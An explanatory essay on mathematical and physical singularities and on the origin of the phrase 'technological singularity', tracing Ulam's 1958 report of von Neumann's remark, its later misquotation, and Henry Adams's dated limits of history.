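# The technological singularity as a limit: von Neumann's remark and the problem of defining the term

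## Limits, asymptotes and singularities in mathematics and physics

"The technological singularity" now refers to a hypothetical future point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for ordinary expectations to hold. In most versions, machines more intelligent than people drive this change. People disagree about what happens at that point and whether it is a date at all. The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it has several meanings. It reached discussions of technology through a 1958 article in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann speaking of progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history.

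### Approaching a level and approaching a date

A quantity has a certain value as its limit if, for any margin, however small, the quantity eventually stays within that margin of the value. It may or may not ever equal the limit. The numbers 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on have the limit 1. If the margin is one in a thousand, every number from 1023/1024 onward is within the margin, though none equals 1. Mathematicians also say that a quantity has the limit infinity if, for any finite level, it eventually rises above that level and stays there.

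A growing quantity can approach a limit without reaching it in two very different ways. One is to level off below a ceiling, as an animal population does in a habitat that can feed only 100 animals (or 100 thousand; the unit doesn't matter). In the usual equation, the population A changes each year by kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling and k sets the pace of growth. With k = 0.1, K = 100 and a start at A = 1, the population grows by 9.9% a year at first, by 5% a year when it stands at 50, and by only 0.1% a year at 99. It passes 50 around year 46 and stands at 99.55 in year 100, but it never reaches 100. The curve is S-shaped, and the level it approaches is called a horizontal asymptote.

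A quantity can also rise without bound as a finite date approaches. For example, A = 10/(10 − t), with t in years, is 1 at t = 0, 2 at t = 5, 10 at t = 9 and 1,000 about four days before t = 10. The graph of A has a vertical asymptote at t = 10. Such a date is usually written t*, and the point is called a finite-time singularity.

Neither curve touches its asymptote. The S-curve can stay accurate forever, but time will reach year 10, where the other formula has no value. For year 11 that formula gives −10, which is impossible for a population. So if A stands for something that has to stay finite, the model must fail by t* at the latest.

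People who build such models generally know this. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of AI systems that speed up AI research, doubts that anyone in the field expects the modelled quantity to become infinite. Some factor left out of the equation limits the growth first, as crowding does in the habitat. Ord adds, in the models' favour, that a curve of this kind can fail some time before the singularity and still be accurate over a huge range of values. If 10/(10 − t), with t in years, held until four days before the end, it would have correctly described a nearly thousandfold rise.

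### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

One equation covers most of the growth curves in this literature:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A changes, k is a constant that scales that rate, and the exponent r determines how strongly the rate depends on the current size of A. If A doubles, the rate is multiplied by 2^r.

When r = 0, growth doesn't depend on the size of A, and A rises in a straight line. When r = 1/2, A grows as the square of time. When r = 1, the yearly addition is proportional to A, as with compound interest, and growth is exponential: A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value and e is about 2.718. When r is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic, and A goes to infinity at a finite time t*.

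It's worth seeing where that date comes from. At height A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/(kA^r). Adding up these times all the way from A₀ to infinity gives a finite total whenever r is greater than 1:

t* = 1 / ((r − 1) k A₀^(r−1))

Starting from A = 1 with k = 0.1, an exponent of 2 puts t* at 10 years, an exponent of 1.1 puts it at 100 years, and an exponent of 1.01 puts it at 1,000 years. At an exponent of exactly 1, there is no finite t*. Any exponent above 1 is enough for an explosion if the equation holds for long enough, but that is a strong assumption when the wait is a thousand years.

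The table compares an exponential with the r = 2 hyperbola. Both start at 1, and both start out growing at 10% a year.

| Year | Exponential, e^(0.1t) | Hyperbola, 10/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.105 | 1.111 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no value |

The curves differ by about 0.5% after one year and just over 2% after two, so either could fit a few years of noisy measurements. By the time the difference is obvious, most of the time before the hyperbola's singularity has passed. Ord makes the same point about real data on AI, saying that the available measures are rough and that the long-run behaviour of these equations is extremely sensitive to small differences near the borderline.

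An exponential curve has no "knee", although people often use the word for the place where growth seems to take off. A plot of e^(0.1t) from year 0 to year 50 looks flat for a long while, then seems to bend upwards around year 30, where it reaches 13.5% of its final height. If the plot runs to year 100 instead, the bend appears around year 80, again at 13.5% of the final height, and the value at year 50 is below 1% of it. The position of the knee therefore depends on where the chart ends. Shifting an exponential in time is the same as multiplying it by a constant, so from every point on the curve, past growth looks slow and future growth looks steep in the same proportions.

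A hyperbola is different, because t* stays put however anyone draws the chart. For the r = 2 curve, an observer can even read off the time left from the current growth rate: it is one divided by that rate. At 10% a year there are 10 years to go. In year 5 the rate is 20% a year, with 5 years to go, and in year 9 it is 100% a year, with one year to go. The observer does have to know that r is 2, and that it will stay 2. (Growth can also outrun every exponential without having a t*, although no choice of r in this equation produces such a case.)

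### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

The hyperbola in the table passes every level within ten years because each doubling takes half as long as the last. It takes 5 years to go from 1 to 2, 2.5 years to go from 2 to 4, and 1.25 years to go from 4 to 8, and the series 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... sums to 10. The exponential, by contrast, takes 6.9 years for every doubling.

The simplest sum of this type is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2. The running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, and the gap to 2 always equals the last term added. That gap eventually shrinks below any positive margin, so 2 is the limit of the running totals, and mathematicians say that the sum converges to 2. If the terms are durations in years, infinitely many steps are finished by the end of year 2.

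Steps that keep getting shorter do not always add up to a finite time. The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + ... shrink towards zero, but their total passes every finite number. This is because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, and so is the sum of the next four terms, of the eight after those, and so on without end. The total grows slowly, taking 12,367 terms to pass 10. A process whose steps last 1 year, half a year, a third of a year and so on would therefore continue forever.

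A small change in the length of the steps can determine whether infinitely many of them take a finite or an infinite time. If the nth step lasts 1/n years, the total is infinite. As Ord notes, raising n to any power above 1 makes the total finite. With steps of 1/n^1.01 years, the whole series finishes in about 100.6 years, even though its millionth step is only 13% shorter than that of the first series.

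### Poles, essential singularities and analytic continuation

A growth curve approaches a singularity from only one side, the past. To classify singularities, mathematicians let the variable approach from every direction, using complex numbers, which have the form x + iy with i² = −1. Each complex number is a point in a plane, where x is the horizontal position and y is the vertical position. The ordinary (real) numbers form the horizontal axis. The functions used in this classification are holomorphic, which means they have a derivative throughout some region of the plane.

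Such a function may behave well everywhere near a point except at the point itself. The entry *Isolated singular point* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics classifies these points by how the function's value behaves as the variable approaches them. If the value has a finite limit, the singularity is removable. For example, (z² − 1)/(z − 1) is undefined at z = 1 but equals z + 1 everywhere else, so assigning it the value 2 at z = 1 removes the singularity. If the value goes to infinity from every direction, the point is a pole, as 0 is for 1/z. If there is no limit, finite or infinite, the point is an essential singularity.

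The standard example of an essential singularity is e^(1/z) at z = 0. As z approaches 0 from the right along the real axis, the value grows without bound, and at z = 0.1 it is e^10, or about 22,000. From the left, the value approaches zero, and at z = −0.1 it is about 0.00005. From directly above or below, the value moves around a circle of radius 1 faster and faster and has no limit.

In any disc around an essential singularity, however small, a function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number. This is the Casorati–Weierstrass theorem, which the encyclopedia sets out under *Essential singular point*. Émile Picard proved the stronger result that the function takes every complex value infinitely often in that disc, with at most one exception. For e^(1/z) the exception is zero. The function equals 5, for instance, at z = 1/(1.609 + 2πni), where 1.609 is the natural logarithm of 5 and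 n is any whole number. This point lies 0.15 from the centre when n = 1 and 0.0016 from it when n = 100, and larger values of n give infinitely many points closer still.

The hyperbola 10/(10 − t) has a pole at t = 10, but a growth curve can have an essential singularity instead. Ord briefly mentions one: if A grows at the rate A(log A)², the solution is e^(1/(t* − t)), which is the standard example with time as the variable. Before t*, this curve rises to infinity like the hyperbola, but faster. The chaotic behaviour appears only to someone who can approach t* from times after it or through complex values of time. Nobody living through a period of growth can do that, so they would find it hard to notice the difference between a pole and an essential singularity.

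Analytic continuation extends a holomorphic function beyond its original domain, so that the extended function is still holomorphic and agrees with the original where both are defined. For example, the sum 1 + z + z² + z³ + ... converges only when z is less than 1 unit from zero, and there it equals 1/(1 − z). But 1/(1 − z) is also defined outside this region. At z = 2 it equals −1, while the sum becomes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + ... and grows without bound. Any two continuations along the same path give the same result.

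The pole at z = 1 blocks the direct path along the real line, but a path through the complex plane can go around it. For some functions, no such path exists. The encyclopedia's entry *Singular point* defines a singular point in general as an obstacle to continuation, and gives a family of sums that includes z + z²/2 + z⁴/4 + z⁸/8 + .... This sum is finite and continuous inside and on the circle of radius 1, yet every point on the circle is singular, so the function cannot be continued beyond it. A singularity can therefore be a point past which a description cannot be extended, even if nothing becomes infinite there.

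A successful continuation need not mean anything outside mathematics. Continuing the hyperbola correctly beyond its pole gives −10 for year 11, which is useless as a population forecast.

### Singularities and horizons in physics

In physics, the word "singularity" is used mostly in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which combines space and time into a four-dimensional spacetime and explains gravity as its curvature. According to *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a singularity is a failure of spacetime itself, either in its geometry or in some other part of its physical make-up, and physicists have no fully satisfactory definition of it. The most widely accepted approach is to identify singularities by paths through spacetime that come to an end. A particle on such a path would "run out of world" after a finite time by its own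 clock. The curvature often, but not always, increases without bound along the path.

A path through spacetime can come to a dead end simply because part of the spacetime has been left out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a flat sheet. If a hole is cut in the sheet, every path that used to cross the hole ends at its edge, and putting the piece back fixes the problem. Physicists therefore extend a spacetime as far as it will go before looking for paths that still come to a dead end. This resembles analytic continuation, where an obstacle counts as a singularity if no extension of the description can get past it.

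Physicists took decades to apply this properly to the most famous example. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild found the solution of Einstein's equations for the spacetime around a spherical mass. It contains the factor 1 − 2m/r, where r indicates how far out a point lies and m is the mass expressed as a length. One term of the solution is multiplied by this factor and another is divided by it. At r = 0 the factor is infinite. At r = 2m, the Schwarzschild radius, the factor is zero, so the term divided by it is infinite. The solution therefore appears to break down equally at both places. The Schwarzschild radius is about three kilometres for the Sun and a little less than a centimetre for the Earth.

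In the Schwarzschild metric, only r = 0 is a physical singularity. The one at r = 2m is a coordinate singularity, which results from the choice of coordinates. Similarly, longitude is undefined at the North Pole because all the meridians meet there, although the Earth's surface is no different at that point.

In *Einstein Against Singularities*, the historian of physics John Norton (2024) discusses a spacetime example that Einstein published with Nathan Rosen in 1935. A rocket in empty, flat spacetime accelerates forever at roughly the strength of Earth's gravity. Its crew uses coordinates in which the ship stands still, and these coordinates break down at a surface one light-year below the ship. The crew drops a ball. In their coordinates, the ball is 0.65 light-years above the surface after one year on the ship's clock, 0.1 after three years and 0.013 after five, and it never arrives. At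 those same moments in the crew's coordinates, a clock on the ball reads 0.76, 0.995 and 0.9999 years, approaching one year. When that clock reaches one year, the ball passes through the surface, where there is nothing at all, and keeps going.

The crew sees the ball approach a limit endlessly, but by the ball's own clock the fall is uneventful and takes a finite time. Both descriptions are correct, so whether something can reach a point may depend on whose clock is used.

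The Schwarzschild radius is a similar case. When Jacques Hadamard asked Einstein in Paris in 1922 what would happen if a star shrank inside that radius, Einstein reportedly called the prospect "an unimaginable misfortune" for the theory. Georges Lemaître showed in 1933 that a change of coordinates removes the singularity there, but hardly anyone took up his result, and Einstein still called it a singularity in 1935 and 1939. According to *Bridging time across null horizons* (2025), the confusion lasted until the 1950s. David Finkelstein's contribution appeared in 1958, the same year as Ulam's article, and Martin Kruskal's followed in 1960.

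Later physicists working on relativity have tended to regard Einstein's treatment of singularities as a beginner's mistake, but Norton makes a good case that it was not. Einstein knew about the alternative view. He took the formulas to be the theory and the geometry to be an aid, and no one-to-one change of variables removes the singularity from the formula. Physicists now give the geometry priority over the formulas. This has served them far better, but it is still a choice, because calling a singularity an artefact of the description presupposes a view about what is being described.

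If the mass has collapsed inside the Schwarzschild radius, an event horizon lies at that radius. This is the boundary around a black hole from inside which nothing can return or be seen. Suppose someone falls in while flashing a light at every tick of her watch. Observers far away receive the flashes at longer and longer intervals and never receive the one she sends as she crosses the horizon. To them she seems to freeze just above it, but she notices nothing unusual as she goes through. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, no combination of local measurements can find the horizon, even in principle, because its position depends on the whole future of the spacetime, including what falls in later.

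Ord applies the idea of a coordinate singularity to growth curves. Suppose the average time a machine runs between failures, A, follows 10/(10 − t), where t is in years. A goes to infinity in year 10. The machine's failure rate is 1/A, or 1 − t/10, which falls in a straight line to zero in the same year. The machine has then stopped failing, which is not paradoxical. So the rule that a model must fail by t* has an exception for quantities that can become infinite without anything impossible happening. Changing the measure doesn't always remove the singularity, however, since the logarithm of A goes to infinity on the same date as A.

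The term "essential singularity" has different meanings in physics and mathematics. Physicists call a singularity essential when no change of coordinates removes it, and *Introduction to black holes* (2008) uses the term this way for the centre of a black hole, r = 0. Mathematicians use it for a point where a function has no limit, finite or infinite. The factor 1 − 2m/r goes to infinity at r = 0 from every direction, so in the mathematical sense that point is a pole, not an essential singularity. The thesis *Excising Curvature Singularities from General Relativity* (2023) points out that real and coordinate singularities can both appear as poles in the formulas, so physicists need a further test to distinguish them, such as whether the curvature becomes infinite. Applied to human history, the mathematical meaning would suggest a time near which no trend settles down, and the physical meaning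 would suggest a breakdown that remains however anyone measures it. Neither meaning requires a quantity that grows to infinity.

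## Von Neumann's remark as Ulam reported it in 1958

Every traceable version of John von Neumann's remark about a singularity goes back to one sentence on page 5 of Stanislaw Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958), a long obituary in the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society. Ulam worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and was a close friend of von Neumann, who had died in Washington on 8 February 1957, aged 53. Von Neumann had worked on set theory, quantum mechanics, game theory, shock waves and electronic computers, and spent his last years on the United States Atomic Energy Commission.

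### The printed sentence and the draft

Ulam writes that one conversation was about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and about how "the mode of human life" was changing. He says that this "gives the appearance of approaching" a point that he calls "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After it, "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". That is the whole remark, and Ulam gives no date, doesn't name the people present, and doesn't put any of it in quotation marks.

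In the sentence just before the one about the singularity, Ulam recalls von Neumann's worry that civilisation might come to care less about abstract science, and quotes him as saying that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". Ulam therefore kept von Neumann's words separate from his own summary of their conversation, and the singularity appears in the summary. The difference is easy to miss because the two sentences follow each other in the same paragraph.

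Ulam sent a draft of his article to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had been a professor. The Institute's archive holds the draft and the letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958). In his covering letter of 30 December 1957, Ulam said that he had a deadline, that the article "was written in haste", and that he would be grateful to hear what to omit or add. Oppenheimer replied on 9 January that it was a "completely beautiful job" and that he "would not change a word".

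The singularity sentence is on page 8 of the typescript, in the same words as in print. Ulam revised the text around it before the Bulletin received the article on 8 February 1958, exactly a year after von Neumann's death. For example, he replaced "divination" of new truths with "intuition" and added a story about a drive past some Civil War battlefields. He evidently had the chance to revise the singularity sentence too and was content with it.

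Oppenheimer's approval is limited evidence that Ulam reported the remark accurately. Oppenheimer had known von Neumann since 1943 and might have noticed something badly out of character. But his reply is a thank-you note of a few lines, and he could not check the wording of a conversation between two other people.

In *Ulam and Rota discuss von Neumann*, a 1974 conversation with the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, Ulam says he first met von Neumann in Warsaw in 1935. His talk with von Neumann about technology could therefore have happened at any time over more than twenty years. The years after Hiroshima seem most likely, but the text doesn't confirm this. Ulam also told Rota about von Neumann's appetite, jokes, stutter and work on automata, but didn't mention the singularity.

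### What the sentence covers

Ulam describes the progress of technology as "ever accelerating." The phrase probably applies to the changes in human life as well, though the grammar is ambiguous. He gives no measure of either. This matters because growth can accelerate, as exponential growth does, without leading to a singularity.

The phrase "gives the appearance of approaching" contains two hedges, since appearances can mislead and something can approach a point without reaching it. The present tense is also a little odd. Someone reporting what a dead friend had said would normally write "gave", so the clause may be Ulam's own comment on the state of the world in 1957. Ulam grew up in Poland, however, so the tense may just be a non-native speaker's English.

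Ulam puts the singularity in the history of the human race, whereas the later term "technological singularity" puts it in technology. Human affairs "as we know them" could not continue past it. That would cover extinction in a nuclear war, but equally a world government or a society that had lost interest in mathematics. The last of these is the worry in the preceding sentence, which deserves more attention than it usually gets because it suggests that the two men were wondering whether the things they cared about would last.

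The remark as Ulam reports it doesn't mention machine intelligence, although three pages later he describes von Neumann's interest in computers, the nervous system, and a theory of automata that von Neumann left unfinished. According to Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, that theory was about the minimum complexity a machine needs before it can reproduce with inherited variation, and so evolve. The theory is much closer to later ideas about machines that design better machines than the singularity remark is, but Ulam doesn't connect the two.

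### Is "essential singularity" a technical term?

Both men knew the term "essential singularity" from complex analysis, where it means a point near which a function has no limit. In *What is a singularity?* (Backreaction, 2014), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder warns readers not to mistake "essential" for filler. She thinks von Neumann was referring to a breakdown of predictability.

Her example is e^(−1/x) near x = 0, a mirror image of the standard example e^(1/z). As x shrinks towards zero from above, the function and all its rates of change approach zero. At x = 0.01, its value already has 43 zeros after the decimal point. A forecaster who reached zero knowing the value and every rate of change would have a list of zeros, exactly as if the function had been zero all along. But at x = −0.1 the function is about 22,000, so even perfect data up to zero would not help the forecaster predict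 the other side.

The obituary gives this reading some support. On the page after the singularity sentence, Ulam writes that von Neumann's enormous knowledge of history shaped his view of the future "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation". A singularity on the path stops such a continuation. So within two pages Ulam describes both von Neumann extending history forward like a function and a point beyond which history can't go on as before. Ulam's draft had "analytic prolongation", a literal version of the French term, which someone took care to replace with the standard English one before the article was printed.

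A paragraph between the two passages describes von Neumann's sense of humour. Ulam says that he liked to make "often ironical" comments on history and society "with a mathematician's formulation", which only mathematicians could appreciate. An essential singularity in the history of the race would fit that description very well. This supports the technical reading, but it also suggests that the phrase was a witty comparison, and it would be a mistake to derive theorems about history from it.

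There are several reasons to doubt that von Neumann meant "essential singularity" in its technical sense. Hossenfelder's function slows to a standstill as it nears the singular point, which fits poorly with ever accelerating progress. Other functions do speed up towards an essential singularity, but from the past this looks much like the approach to a pole. A forecaster who can only move forward in time cannot get past a pole either. So if von Neumann meant that the future becomes unpredictable, "essential" adds very little to "singularity".

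"Essential" also has an everyday meaning, and both men used the word that way. In 1955 von Neumann wrote of technology's "essential safety factor", and in 1974 Ulam told Rota about having seen "the essential point" of a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. An ordinary reader in 1958 would have taken "some essential singularity" to mean some fundamental and unique event, and the sentence makes sense with that meaning.

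Finally, the words may be Ulam's. He told Rota that von Neumann seemed to think formally even where most mathematicians use pictures, so a precise term would have been in character. But Ulam wrote the version we have, quickly and from memory, and we don't know when the conversation took place. An argument based on one adjective therefore depends on Ulam's choice of words at least as much as on von Neumann's.

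The possible meanings have quite different consequences:

| Meaning of "essential singularity" | Growth on the way there | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| The term in complex analysis | May be explosive, may die away | Extrapolation fails at the point |
| A loose name for a finite-time singularity | Goes to infinity at a date | The growth model fails by that date |
| The term in physics, a breakdown that no change of coordinates removes | Nothing in particular | The theory has no account of what follows |
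| Ordinary English, a fundamental and unique break | Nothing in particular | May or may not be possible |

The physicists' meaning is the least likely, since physicists were still distinguishing real singularities from coordinate ones when Ulam wrote. Of the other meanings, the best guess is probably the everyday one, with a joking allusion to the mathematical one. Infinite growth has the least support as a reading of the remark, because nothing in the sentence becomes infinite. Unpredictability has more, because analytic continuation comes up on the next page. But the sentence itself is about whether human affairs could continue, which doesn't imply unpredictability, since a person could in principle foresee their end and even what would replace them.

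### "Can We Survive Technology?"

Von Neumann published his own account of accelerating technology, *Can We Survive Technology?*, in Fortune in June 1955. The essay is a far better guide to his views than Ulam's sentence because it appeared under his own name and contains an argument. It runs to sixteen pages in his collected works.

Von Neumann begins by describing a crisis in which technological progress now has to take place in an environment that is "undersized and underorganized". The industrial revolution had brought more energy, better control and faster communication, and each of these made the others more effective. Von Neumann says that these gains mostly didn't make things happen sooner, because human reaction times and habits fix the time that most processes take. Faster technology instead allowed people to do larger things in the same time, so companies, armies and states grew.

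The size of the Earth limits that kind of growth, and von Neumann thought the world had reached that limit or come very close. He pointed to war as evidence. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a major military defeat, and aircraft and nuclear weapons had since made every country too small. He expected existing nations to be as unstable in war as Manhattan would have been in a war fought with the weapons of 1900.

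This is a limit in the ordinary sense, and it differs from a finite-time singularity in almost every respect. The growing quantity is the area that a single operation affects. Its limit is finite and known, the quantity can reach it, and anyone can check it on a map. The room that used to make technological progress safe runs out, but von Neumann says explicitly that the limit doesn't apply to progress itself.

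A finite-time singularity would need ever-shorter steps, and von Neumann's point about human reaction times explains why history hadn't produced them. But he adds that once the Earth is full, expanding the area of operations can no longer absorb further acceleration. He feared that even a minor invention in weapons might decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. This is the closest the essay comes to the singularity Ulam reported, and its worry is that political institutions are too slow.

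Von Neumann's examples look ahead to about 1980. He thought energy might be free within a few decades, "just like the unmetered air". He also expected industrial-scale transmutation of the elements, and automatic machines that would control factories and help to plan economies. The biggest machines of the day had up to 10,000 vacuum tubes and made only a few errors per day or week. He doesn't mention the possibility of machines more intelligent than people.

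"Can We Survive Technology?", von Neumann's 1955 essay, gives more space to the climate than to computers. He wrote that carbon dioxide from burning coal and oil may already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He thought people could melt ice sheets by spreading a thin layer of coloured material on them, at a cost comparable to that of building the railways, and that such intervention would probably come within a few decades. He imagined countries using climate control as a weapon, and expected it to bind nations' affairs together more thoroughly than the threat of nuclear war had. His remark about carbon dioxide has held up very well, but the free energy and deliberate weather control he anticipated have not arrived.

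Von Neumann rejected stopping invention, or even banning only the dangerous inventions, for several reasons. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate them for long. He said military secrecy works for perhaps five years, and a division of technology into good and bad kinds would break down within ten. A ban would have to hold everywhere, and an authority strong enough to enforce it would already have solved the world's political problems. He also thought that giving up invention went against the spirit of the industrial age. People might do it after a catastrophe, but the recent wars hadn't come close to persuading them.

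Von Neumann concludes that "for progress there is no cure" and that people can only make a long series of small, correct decisions. He asks for patience, flexibility and intelligence, and notes that humanity has come through similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble".

The essay also contains something like the unpredictability that Hossenfelder finds in Ulam's sentence. Von Neumann writes that even modest technological changes transform political and social relationships, and that experience shows these transformations are "not a priori predictable" and most early guesses about them are wrong. But he presents this as normal for past and future inventions alike, and describes no date at which prediction suddenly fails. He also makes fairly detailed guesses about the next 25 years, so he can't have thought that forecasting was hopeless.

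Von Neumann's *Fortune* essay and Ulam's sentence both connect accelerating technology with changes in how people live, and both describe existing arrangements that can't continue. If von Neumann used the word "singularity" in conversation, he may have meant roughly the crisis he described in the essay. That is a guess, and the essay doesn't use the word.

### Other remarks from the period

Several other statements by von Neumann bear on the subject, and their sources vary a great deal in quality.

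Von Neumann's most useful statement on growth is a short address, "Defense in Atomic War", printed under his own name in his collected works. He says that the overall capacity of computing machines had probably "nearly doubled every year" since 1945. He calls this astounding because it amounts to a thousandfold increase in ten years, and he knew of one case where capacity had grown three or four thousandfold since 1946, which would be a doubling about every nine months. The yearly doubling is the only growth rate he gives in any of these statements, and it is exponential, so it does not lead to a finite-time singularity.

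The closest thing to a verbatim record of von Neumann's speech is the transcript of his testimony at Oppenheimer's security hearing on 27 April 1954, reprinted in Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002). Von Neumann was explaining why Oppenheimer had handled an approach from a possible spy so badly in 1943. He said the scientists of the wartime bomb project were "all little children" in a situation where they suddenly had "something with which one could blow up the world". Nobody had prepared them for it, he said, and they had to work out their code of conduct as they went along. He called their new surroundings a "Buck Rogers universe", after the science-fiction hero.

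Von Neumann described, under oath, a technological break after which human affairs as people knew them did not continue. He said some people adapted in two months and others took a year or two. He was defending a colleague, which gave him a reason to stress both the shock and the recovery. Still, his testimony is hard to reconcile with the idea of a point beyond which nobody could adapt.

Von Neumann's 1949 lectures on machines suggest he thought their development might be about to level off. The philosopher Arthur Burks edited the lectures for publication after von Neumann's death, and the text is good evidence of his views, although Burks replaced some passages with his own summaries. Von Neumann estimated that the computers of the time used about 200,000 times as much energy per elementary operation as a nerve cell does. He thought it quite possible that engineers were "not too far from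 the limits of complication" for artificial automata, unless someone had fundamental new insights into the theory of information. He added that one should be careful with such statements because "they can sound awfully ridiculous 5 years later".

The least reliable source is Singularity Weblog, which repeats a definition attributed to von Neumann of the singularity as the moment when technological progress becomes "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated". The site calls the definition "alleged" and gives no source. There is no reason to think that von Neumann said it, though if he had, it would settle several of the questions above in favour of unpredictability.

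### His record as a forecaster

Ulam's obituary of von Neumann also includes a story from around 1930 that bears on how far to trust his sense of where history was going. Von Neumann was then a junior lecturer in Germany, where most of the forty or so lecturers in his position expected to become professors soon. He calculated that about three posts would open up in the next three years, expected politics to make intellectual work very difficult, and took a job at Princeton.

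According to Ulam, most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War, and about the war itself, were "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once, a forecast that Ulam reports "proved fortunately wrong". Ulam suggests that von Neumann took too rational a view of what causes historical events, perhaps because he relied too heavily on formal game theory.

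None of this is a proper track record, because Ulam was a friend writing from memory, he lists no individual forecasts about the war, and people tend to remember the predictions that came true. Ulam's explanation for the failure is ordinary: his friend had the wrong model of how governments behave. If history had been approaching a singularity in von Neumann's lifetime, one might instead expect even the best extrapolation to break down there. By 1955 von Neumann had become more careful, writing that it would be "presumptuous" to give a firm answer on whether war would come before 1980.

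### How the paraphrase became a quotation

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge still attributed the remark accurately in his 1993 paper on superhuman intelligence. He wrote that Ulam "paraphrased" von Neumann and kept Ulam's opening words about a conversation, so readers could see that Ulam was describing a talk with von Neumann.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil changed more of Ulam's sentence. In The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he drops the opening words and writes that von Neumann "was quoted as saying" the rest. He also replaces the phrase about changes in human life with an ellipsis, so that only technology approaches the singularity. He then credits von Neumann with observing that human progress is exponential, though Ulam's sentence refers only to acceleration, not to a particular growth curve.

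According to Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* in January 2013, von Neumann coined the term "singularity" for this purpose in the mid-1950s. The article presented Ulam's words, in quotation marks, as what von Neumann "spoke of", and gave no source for the decade. A few paragraphs later it credited Vinge with coining "technological singularity". The "spoke of" wording was still there in September 2014, and many people probably learned of the remark from Wikipedia.

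Some later sources gave 1958, the year of Ulam's obituary of von Neumann, as the year of the conversation itself. *QuickStudy*, a short explainer in the German computer magazine Computerwoche, dates the talk between the two men to 1958, at least ten months after von Neumann's death. Rob Toews's list of AI quotations in Forbes gave the same year and attributed the words to von Neumann. Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, pointed out that von Neumann had died in 1957 and that the words were Ulam's.

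The Forbes version also makes a small grammatical change that seriously distorts Ulam's report. Ulam gave technology and changes in human life as the topic of a conversation, then added a clause beginning "which gives". Forbes makes them the subject of a main clause and corrects the verb to "give". The result is a complete sentence that someone could have said, and it makes a flat assertion about history that Ulam never attributed to von Neumann.

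Corrections have been only partly successful. A March 2026 copy of the Wikipedia article *Technological singularity*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, correctly says that Ulam was reporting an earlier discussion, but it omits "ever" and "the mode of" from the quotation. In June 2026 the consultancy Global Advisors (2026) still described von Neumann as "warning" of an essential singularity, citing "biographers and colleagues", although the only source was one colleague, Ulam, who didn't call the remark a warning.

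## Two dated limits, from Henry Adams in 1909 and Heinz von Foerster in 1960

Two other attempts to find a limit in human history include a date and a measurable quantity, which Ulam's sentence about von Neumann lacks. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams calculated that human thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921 or, failing that, in about 2025. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois calculated that the human population would go to infinity on 13 November 2026. None of them was writing about intelligent machines. All three dates have now passed, and both calculations are short enough to check by hand.

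### Coal, steamships and the law of acceleration

In "A Law of Acceleration" (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, *The Education of Henry Adams*, Adams looks for a number to represent progress and chooses the useful power that the world got from coal. By his rough estimate, it had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He tested this rate on ocean steamers, starting from the 30,000-horsepower ship that a passenger could take in 1905. Halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough.

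A constant doubling time gives only exponential growth. Adams got his acceleration by guessing that power had doubled more slowly in the eighteenth century, only every 25 or 50 years. He also tried a "formula of squares", in which the pull of nature's forces on the mind in one century is the square of their pull in the century before. He admitted that any other formula would do as well.

Adams expected Americans living in the year 2000 to control "unlimited power". He thought the mind would have to "jump" within a generation. He left open whether it would then find a new equilibrium, break up like a meteor or stop growing like a plant.

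### Square roots of time

Adams put dates on the jump in his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", finished on 1 January 1909. His brother Brooks published it posthumously in Adams's *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). The title alludes to physics, where water passes through the phases of ice, liquid and steam. Adams believed that human thought changes phase in a similar way, and that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before.

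| Phase | How people think | Length in years | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | In terms of gods and occult powers | 90,000 | 1600 |
| Mechanical | In terms of matter and motion | 300 | 1900 |
| Electric | In terms of electromagnetism | About 17.5 | 1917 |
| Ethereal | In pure mathematics and metaphysics | About 4 | 1921 |

Adams was unsure when the Mechanical Phase ended, so he also tried making it a hundred years longer. It then lasts 400 years, the Electric Phase 20 and the Ethereal Phase about 4.5, which puts the end of the last phase in 2024. Adams rounded this to "about 2025". He called the effect on the last phase negligible, and its length does barely change, but its date moves by a century.

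Adams gave no reason why the series should stop after the Ethereal Phase. If it continues, the next phases last 2.04, 1.43, 1.20, 1.09 and 1.05 years. Taking the square root of any number above 1 more than halves its distance from 1, so the phases approach one year but always last longer than that. Infinitely many such phases would take forever, so Adams's rule has no finite end. A new phase would have begun roughly once a year since the 1920s, and more than a hundred would have passed by now.

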